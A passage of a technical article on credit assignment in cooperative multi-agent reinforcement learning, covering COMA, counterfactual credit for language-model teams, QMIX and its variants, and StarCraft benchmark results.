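| Cooking in a cramped kitchen | Papadopoulos and colleagues | 0.20 | 286.80 | 280.00 |
| Covering 5 landmarks | Papadopoulos and colleagues | −2,003 | −2,313 | −1,910 |

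Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings for these three methods, which might have put COMA at a disadvantage. But poor tuning is unlikely to be the main reason for its poor results, because COMA did just as badly in the earlier benchmark, where every method was tuned. MAA2C and MAPPO have weaknesses too, each scoring below 15 in a cooperative version of the video game Pong, where QMIX scored about 200.

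### Why COMA fell behind

Papoudakis and colleagues found "very high variance" in COMA's counterfactual advantages. This is compatible with the variance proof, because a real critic makes errors and both terms in COMA's advantage are the critic's predictions. MAA2C instead compares its critic's prediction with a target that includes rewards the team actually received.

Suppose COMA's critic wrongly values retreating at 14 instead of 4. The baseline rises to 11, so attacking gets an advantage of −1 and retreating gets +3. The agent learns to retreat until enough experience corrects the critic. The critic also has more to learn than a state-value critic, because it must estimate values for combinations of actions that the team rarely tries.

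Papoudakis and colleagues suggest that large networks of this kind need more frequent rewards. In their warehouse tasks, robots earn a reward only after a complete delivery, and COMA learned nothing useful. In repeated games with nine joint actions, COMA did as well as MAA2C and MAPPO. Both results fit the explanation, but neither separates critic error from other causes.

A separate problem affects any critic that receives the true state but not the agents' histories. Suppose a soldier looks behind a hill for an enemy. Looking changes what the soldier knows but not where the enemy is, so the critic assigns the same value before and after and can't represent the benefit of looking. Lyu, Baisero and colleagues proved in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that the resulting bias in the policy gradient can be arbitrarily large. They also showed that COMA's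 convergence argument holds only when agents observe the full state.

Lyu and colleagues recommend giving the critic both the state and the agents' histories, which removes the bias but in theory increases variance. According to *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024), such critics often perform best.

The bias alone cannot explain why COMA trails MAA2C and MAPPO, since their standard versions also use the state. It also made little difference on most of the popular benchmarks Lyu and colleagues tried, because too little is hidden from the agents in those tasks.

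### Credit in teams of language models

In 2026 several groups applied counterfactual credit to teams of language models, which often receive a single reward for their final answer. In *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, Li, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of models in which a "Thinker" writes out reasoning and a "Solver" gives the answer. The Thinker's credit is the team's reward minus the reward the Solver gets alone. This is a difference reward in which the Thinker's default action is to write nothing.

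Compared with a shared reward under the same training algorithm, the method raised accuracy on the MATH500 mathematics test by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points across four models. Results on other tests were mixed. On AMC23, another mathematics test, the change ranged from a gain of 15 points to a loss of 12.5. The method also needed extra computation to run the Solver alone.

The drawback of removing a message is that the Solver then works from a prompt it would not normally receive. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Trace Is the State*, instead replace the message with another that the same model could have written, then run the team from that point to the end. Their method, C3, actually runs the alternatives, whereas COMA's critic only estimates their results. This is possible because a team that communicates entirely in text can restart from any message, provided the written record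 contains everything that affects what follows, whereas StarCraft cannot return to an earlier moment.

In C3's main experiment, one model writes a plan and another solves the problem. C3 samples two plans per problem and four solutions per plan. If one plan leads to three correct solutions and the other to one, their average rewards are 0.75 and 0.25. C3 scores each plan by subtracting the other plan's average from its own, so the first gets +0.5 and the second −0.5. COMA would average over every possible action, but there are too many possible messages to list, so C3 compares each sampled message with the others.

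Chen and colleagues also tested a learned critic on the same task. As a reference, they ranked alternative messages by running each one 16 times. C3's estimates from four runs had a rank correlation of 0.69 with this ranking, where 1 is perfect agreement. A critic trained on the same data reached 0.29, and it still did worse than C3 when given up to four times as much data. This supports the idea that critic errors explain COMA's weakness, though the setting is very different.

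After training, the C3 team solved 82.8% of the MATH500 problems. A team trained with the same credit for both models solved 74.5%, and one trained with MAPPO solved 69.3%.

Running the alternatives does not always produce a useful signal. Chen and colleagues split the repeated runs in half and checked whether both halves ranked the opening messages in the same order. The correlation was 0.64 for a team of two but 0.01 for a chain of ten, where the first message made very little difference to the final result. The method's guarantee also no longer holds if a message changes something outside the record, such as an external database.

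Each rerun also needs a new reward, which can take considerable resources to obtain. *COSAC* (Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a simple regression to estimate how much each agent's choice adds to the team's reward. It then samples how later agents would respond to a different choice, without scoring the results. COMA keeps teammates' actions fixed, which suits agents that act at the same time but misses these responses when agents take turns. In a coding task, COSAC reduced the reward lost during training by 61% compared with giving every agent the same credit. Its basic version assumes that the agents' contributions add up, so its estimates are biased when one agent's choice is useful only in combination with another's.

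## QMIX: splitting the team's value among its agents

COMA trains a policy for each agent using a central critic. In QMIX, each agent instead learns a value for each of its own actions and picks the action with the highest value. These separate choices have to produce a good joint action, although no agent knows what the others will do.

### The requirement

QMIX starts from one requirement: if every agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team must get the joint action with the highest team value. In symbols,

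argmax Q_tot(**τ**, **u**) = (argmax Q₁(τ₁, u₁), …, argmax Qₙ(τₙ, uₙ)).

Here Q_tot is the team's Q-value, Q₁ to Qₙ are the agents' individual Q-values, **τ** stands for all the agents' histories, and argmax means the action with the highest value. Later papers call this condition the individual-global-max principle.

A team that meets the requirement can act without communicating. Training also takes much less computation, because the algorithm compares 50 individual values instead of 100,000 joint ones to find the best next joint action for the squad of five.

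Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Peter Sunehag and colleagues introduced in 2017, meet the requirement by adding the individual values. Each agent's choice affects only its own term, so the sum is highest when each agent picks the action it values most. Training compares only the sum with the team's rewards, so an individual value does not predict a return by itself and serves mainly to rank the agent's actions.

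Rashid and colleagues realised that a sum is stricter than necessary. It is enough that the team value never falls when an individual value rises:

∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.

To see why, suppose the agents start from any joint action and switch, one at a time, to the action each values most. No switch lowers an individual value, so none lowers the team value. The final joint action is therefore at least as good as any other.

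### How the networks fit together

QMIX learns from stored episodes. At each step of an episode, training works like this:

1. Each agent's recurrent network reads the agent's current observation and previous action, and outputs a value for every action it could take.
2. A mixing network takes the values of the actions the agents actually chose and combines them into Q_tot. Its weights are never negative, so its output cannot fall when an input rises.
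3. Hypernetworks, which are networks that produce the weights of another network, read the full state of the game and set the mixing network's weights. Taking the absolute value of their output keeps those weights from being negative.
4. The algorithm compares Q_tot with the usual Q-learning target and sends the error back through the mixing network to the agents.

QMIX uses the state to set the mixing network's weights, through hypernetworks, and not as an input to the network, so the state can raise or lower the team value in any way. The hypernetworks also produce the constants that the mixing network adds, and these can be negative. If the state were an input, the non-negative weights would restrict its effect as they restrict the effect of the agents' values. For example, the team value could never fall as the enemies' health rose, although healthier enemies are bad for the team.

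This design also assigns credit. If the mixing network gives one soldier's value a weight of 2 and another's a weight of 0.1, an error in the team value produces a gradient 20 times as large for the first soldier's estimate as for the second's. After training, the agents no longer need the mixing network or the hypernetworks.

### A game that VDN gets wrong

Rashid and colleagues used a small game to show the benefit of the looser condition. Agent 1 first chooses between two branches. In one, the team receives 7 whatever the agents do next. In the other, each agent picks A or B, and the team receives 8 if both pick B, 1 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The best plan is for agent 1 to choose the second branch and for both agents to pick B.

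The table shows the second branch. The additive fit is the sum of individual values that has the smallest squared error. The last two columns show the values the methods learned from 5,000 episodes of random play.

| Actions | True reward | Best additive fit | VDN learned | QMIX learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A | 0 | −1.5 | −1.87 | 0.00 |
| A, B | 1 | 2.5 | 2.31 | 1.00 |
| B, A | 1 | 2.5 | 2.33 | 1.00 |
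| B, B | 8 | 6.5 | 6.51 | 8.00 |

VDN adds the agents' values together, so switching one agent from A to B must change the total by the same amount whatever its partner does. In this branch, the switch actually adds 1 if the partner picks A and 7 if the partner picks B, and VDN learns 4. It still ranks B, B highest within the branch, but it values the branch at about 6.5, so it chooses the other branch, which guarantees 7. QMIX can give each agent a value of 0 for A and 1 for B, then map totals of 0, 1 and 2 to team values of 0, 1 and 8. It learns the correct values and earns 8.

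### A game that QMIX gets wrong

QMIX has trouble when an agent's best action depends on what its partner does at the same moment. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with the following payoffs. (They are a different group from the developers of Other-Play.)

| | Partner: action 1 | Partner: action 2 | Partner: action 3 |
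|---|---|---|---|
| Agent: action 1 | 12 | −12 | −12 |
| Agent: action 2 | −12 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent: action 3 | −12 | 0 | 0 |

An agent should choose action 1 if its partner does, and avoid it otherwise. Individual values can't represent this, because they rank an agent's actions the same way whatever the partner does. QMIX may learn a value of −12 for every outcome that involves action 1 and 0 for the rest, so both agents avoid action 1 and the team gets a reward of 0.

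The constraint does not force this result, because it also allows estimates of 12 for the best outcome and −6 for the other eight. Their total squared error over the nine outcomes is 288, compared with 576 for the estimates above. The result also depends on which actions the agents try during training. Action 1 earns a higher average reward than the others only if the partner picks it more than a third of the time. Once both agents prefer the other actions, they pick action 1 only when exploring, which is too rarely to meet that threshold. When Hu and colleagues reduced the penalty from −12 to −0.5, which lowers the threshold to about 4%, QMIX found the best outcome.

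### From six maps to a benchmark

In 2018 Rashid and colleagues tested QMIX against VDN and independent Q-learning on six StarCraft II maps, with 20 training runs per method on each. Three maps had only marines. The other three mixed short-range zealots with long-range stalkers, and one of these also had a colossus. Both sides had the same units on every map.

Independent Q-learning never learned to win consistently. QMIX and VDN performed about equally with eight marines on each side, but QMIX was clearly better on the mixed maps. On the two largest of these, VDN did worse than a simple script that attacks the nearest enemy until it dies. QMIX's zealots learned to block the enemy zealots while the stalkers fired from a safe distance. On the smallest mixed map, VDN's units ran left and then attacked whatever came into range, regardless of position.

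The following year, much of the same team, including Foerster, turned the task into a public benchmark. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced 14 maps, known as SMAC, with up to 27 agents, and came with code for QMIX and its competitors. The table gives win rates in per cent on some of the maps, each the median of five runs. The last row averages the medians for all 14 maps.

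| Map | Independent Q-learning | COMA | VDN | QMIX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots on each side | 75 | 43 | 97 | 99 |
| 3 stalkers and 5 zealots on each side | 10 | 1 | 84 | 97 |
| 20 zerglings and 4 banelings on each side | 99 | 64 | 94 | 85 |
| 5 marines against 6 | 49 | 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 27 marines against 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
| 10 mixed units against 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 69 |
| Corridor: 6 zealots against 24 zerglings | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
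| Average of all 14 maps | 31 | 18 | 53 | 65 |

COMA came last on average, behind even independent Q-learning. Samvelyan and colleagues attribute this to COMA's inability to reuse old experience, which the Q-learning methods can do. In a later test on two maps, giving COMA's critic a structure much like QMIX's made little difference, which ruled out the critic's structure as an alternative explanation.

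QMIX became the standard method for comparison on SMAC, although it did not perform best on every map. Independent Q-learning beat it on the map with zerglings and banelings, and no method made real progress on corridor, where the zealots must block a narrow passage to avoid being surrounded.

### Why QMIX beat VDN

The two-step game suggests that QMIX performs better because it can represent more complicated team values. Early tests seemed to support this. In 2018, Rashid and colleagues removed parts of QMIX and found that it needed both the full state and a non-linear mixing network to do well on maps with mixed units.

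Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) changed the explanation in the longer journal version, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They found that, on the SMAC maps they studied, the trained mixing networks were close to weighted sums for nearly all of each battle. They then compared two versions of QMIX that could learn only weighted sums, one with a single layer and the other with two. Both can represent the same functions, but the two-layer version performed much better and nearly matched the full QMIX. The extra layer seems to help because it makes the weights easier to learn.

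The state was still essential. Adding a state term to VDN closed part of the gap to QMIX, and larger agent networks also helped VDN but did not close the gap. QMIX's advantage in these battles therefore came mainly from weights that change with the state and train quickly, and much less from its ability to represent a game like the one with rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 8.

### Relaxing the constraint

Researchers, including some of QMIX's own developers, then turned to the games QMIX cannot represent. Three of their methods keep the requirement that individual choices produce the best joint action, but loosen the constraint QMIX uses to meet it or change how training applies it:

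- **QTRAN**, published by Kyunghwan Son and colleagues in 2019, learns an unrestricted team value alongside a VDN-style sum. The sum must match the team value at the joint action the agents prefer and be at least as high everywhere else. Enforcing this exactly takes too much computation, so QTRAN uses penalties instead.
- **QPLEX**, published by Jianhao Wang and colleagues in 2020, splits the team value into a state value and an advantage, and constrains only the advantage. In theory it can represent every team value that meets the requirement.
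- **Weighted QMIX** keeps the constraint but changes which errors matter most in training. It also learns a second, unrestricted team value to provide better targets.

In *Weighted QMIX*, Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues (2020) argue that ordinary QMIX can fail because its loss weights all joint actions equally, so errors on many poor ones can outweigh an error on the best. One version of their method gives full weight to underestimates and less to overestimates. They prove that, in an idealised setting, a small enough weight on overestimates makes the method recover the best joint action.

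In a task where eight predators hunt prey and the team loses 2 points whenever a predator attempts a capture alone, QMIX never achieved a positive score, and QPLEX also failed. Weighted QMIX solved the task faster than QTRAN. In StarCraft, Weighted QMIX performed better than QMIX when training included long periods of random exploration, but it did poorly on the corridor map. Changing the design of its second network improved that result considerably, so the poor performance was partly due to the added complexity. QTRAN did worse still, barely beating independent Q-learning on fairly easy SMAC maps.

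### The retuning study

Hu and colleagues suspected that many reported improvements over QMIX came from implementation details, because the competing methods used different settings. They tried a different optimiser, targets that look several steps ahead, larger networks and longer exploration. When they tuned QMIX separately for each map, its best win rate rose from 0 to 100% on the corridor map, and from 3% to 93% on a map where three stalkers and five zealots fight three stalkers and six zealots.

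For a fairer comparison, they then tuned each method on two maps and used the resulting settings everywhere. The averages below cover nine of the harder SMAC maps and one predator-prey task.

| Method | Constraint on the team value | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Must be a sum of individual values | 91.2% |
| QMIX | Must never fall when an individual value rises | 94.9% |
| QPLEX | Applies only to the advantage | 92.5% |
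| Weighted QMIX | Relaxed through weighting and a second network | 90.5% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that QMIX outperforms its variants and that scores fall as the constraint loosens. But VDN has the strictest constraint and scored below both QMIX and QPLEX, so the ranking does not show that a stricter constraint is better. The differences are also small. Most of QMIX's lead over VDN comes from a single map, where QMIX won 75% of games and VDN won 43%.

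Hu and colleagues ran a better test, using an actor-critic method with a QMIX-style mixing network as its critic. This method doesn't need the constraint to choose actions, so they could remove the constraint and leave everything else the same. In StarCraft and a predator-prey task, the method learned better with the constraint. They think this is because the constraint rules out many useless settings of the network, and because StarCraft rewards, which come mostly from damage and kills, divide naturally among the agents. They expect less constrained methods to do better in tasks where rewards do not divide this way.

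### What SMAC was measuring

SMAC turned out to be a weak test of teamwork under partial observability. In *SMACv2*, which Foerster also co-wrote, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained agents that saw only their own identity number and the current time step, so the agents could do little more than replay a memorised sequence of actions. They did as well as agents with normal observations on four maps, including the one with three stalkers and five zealots on each side. They failed to learn a good policy on only four maps, including corridor.

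This works because each SMAC map always starts with the same units in the same places. SMACv2 randomises both, and agents without observations fail on every map. Ellis and colleagues found that QMIX generally did better on SMACv2 than MAPPO, the policy gradient method that had overtaken COMA, though QMIX needed more memory. QPLEX did worse than QMIX on several maps. QMIX's good results therefore did not depend on fixed starting positions. Every method won few games when its 20 units faced 23 enemies.

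### Can agents do without the constraint?

Two recent papers return to games that QMIX cannot represent. In *Beyond Monotonicity*, Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025) removed the constraint from QMIX. Their agents mostly chose the actions they valued most, with some exploration, and learned from the next action the team took instead of the one with the highest estimated value. In the game with payoffs of 12 and −12, they learned all nine payoffs correctly. The two agents valued action 1 at 8.1 and 7.4 and the others at about −4, so they chose it and earned 12, while standard QMIX earned 0. In another game, where the agents could safely earn 10, the new method again earned 12 and QMIX earned 10.

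Without the constraint, a network can predict every payoff correctly even though the individual values are highest for the wrong action. Hu and colleagues proved that, in single-state games and under certain assumptions, such solutions are unstable when agents act almost greedily, so a small disturbance can push learning away from them. Under the same conditions, solutions whose individual values are highest for the best joint action are stable. This correction disappears when agents act purely at random, because their values no longer influence which actions they try.

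The method also beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on corridor, two other SMAC maps and three football tasks. In those tests it received a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states, so the results don't show how much removing the constraint helped. They don't directly contradict the 2021 study, because that study removed the constraint from actor-critic methods.

In *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) study where learning can get stuck in methods that factorise the team's value. They call a joint action a stable point if agents that currently prefer it still prefer it after further training. QPLEX can have several poor stable points, so its result depends on where learning starts. For Weighted QMIX, they give a game in which the best joint action, with a payoff of 4, is not stable for any choice of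 weight, which challenges the method's guarantee.

Tao and colleagues' solution is to learn in rounds. In each round, a joint action's payoff is how much it improves on the previous round's choice, or zero if it is worse. In the 12 and −12 game, for example, if the first round ended with a payoff of 0, every −12 would become 0 in the next round. Action 1 would then carry no penalty, and a method with QMIX's constraint could represent the new payoffs exactly. They report that this approach outperformed existing methods in predator-prey tasks and on SMAC.

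QMIX's way of dividing a team's value has also spread beyond games: a method called Agent Q-Mix applies it to teams of language models.
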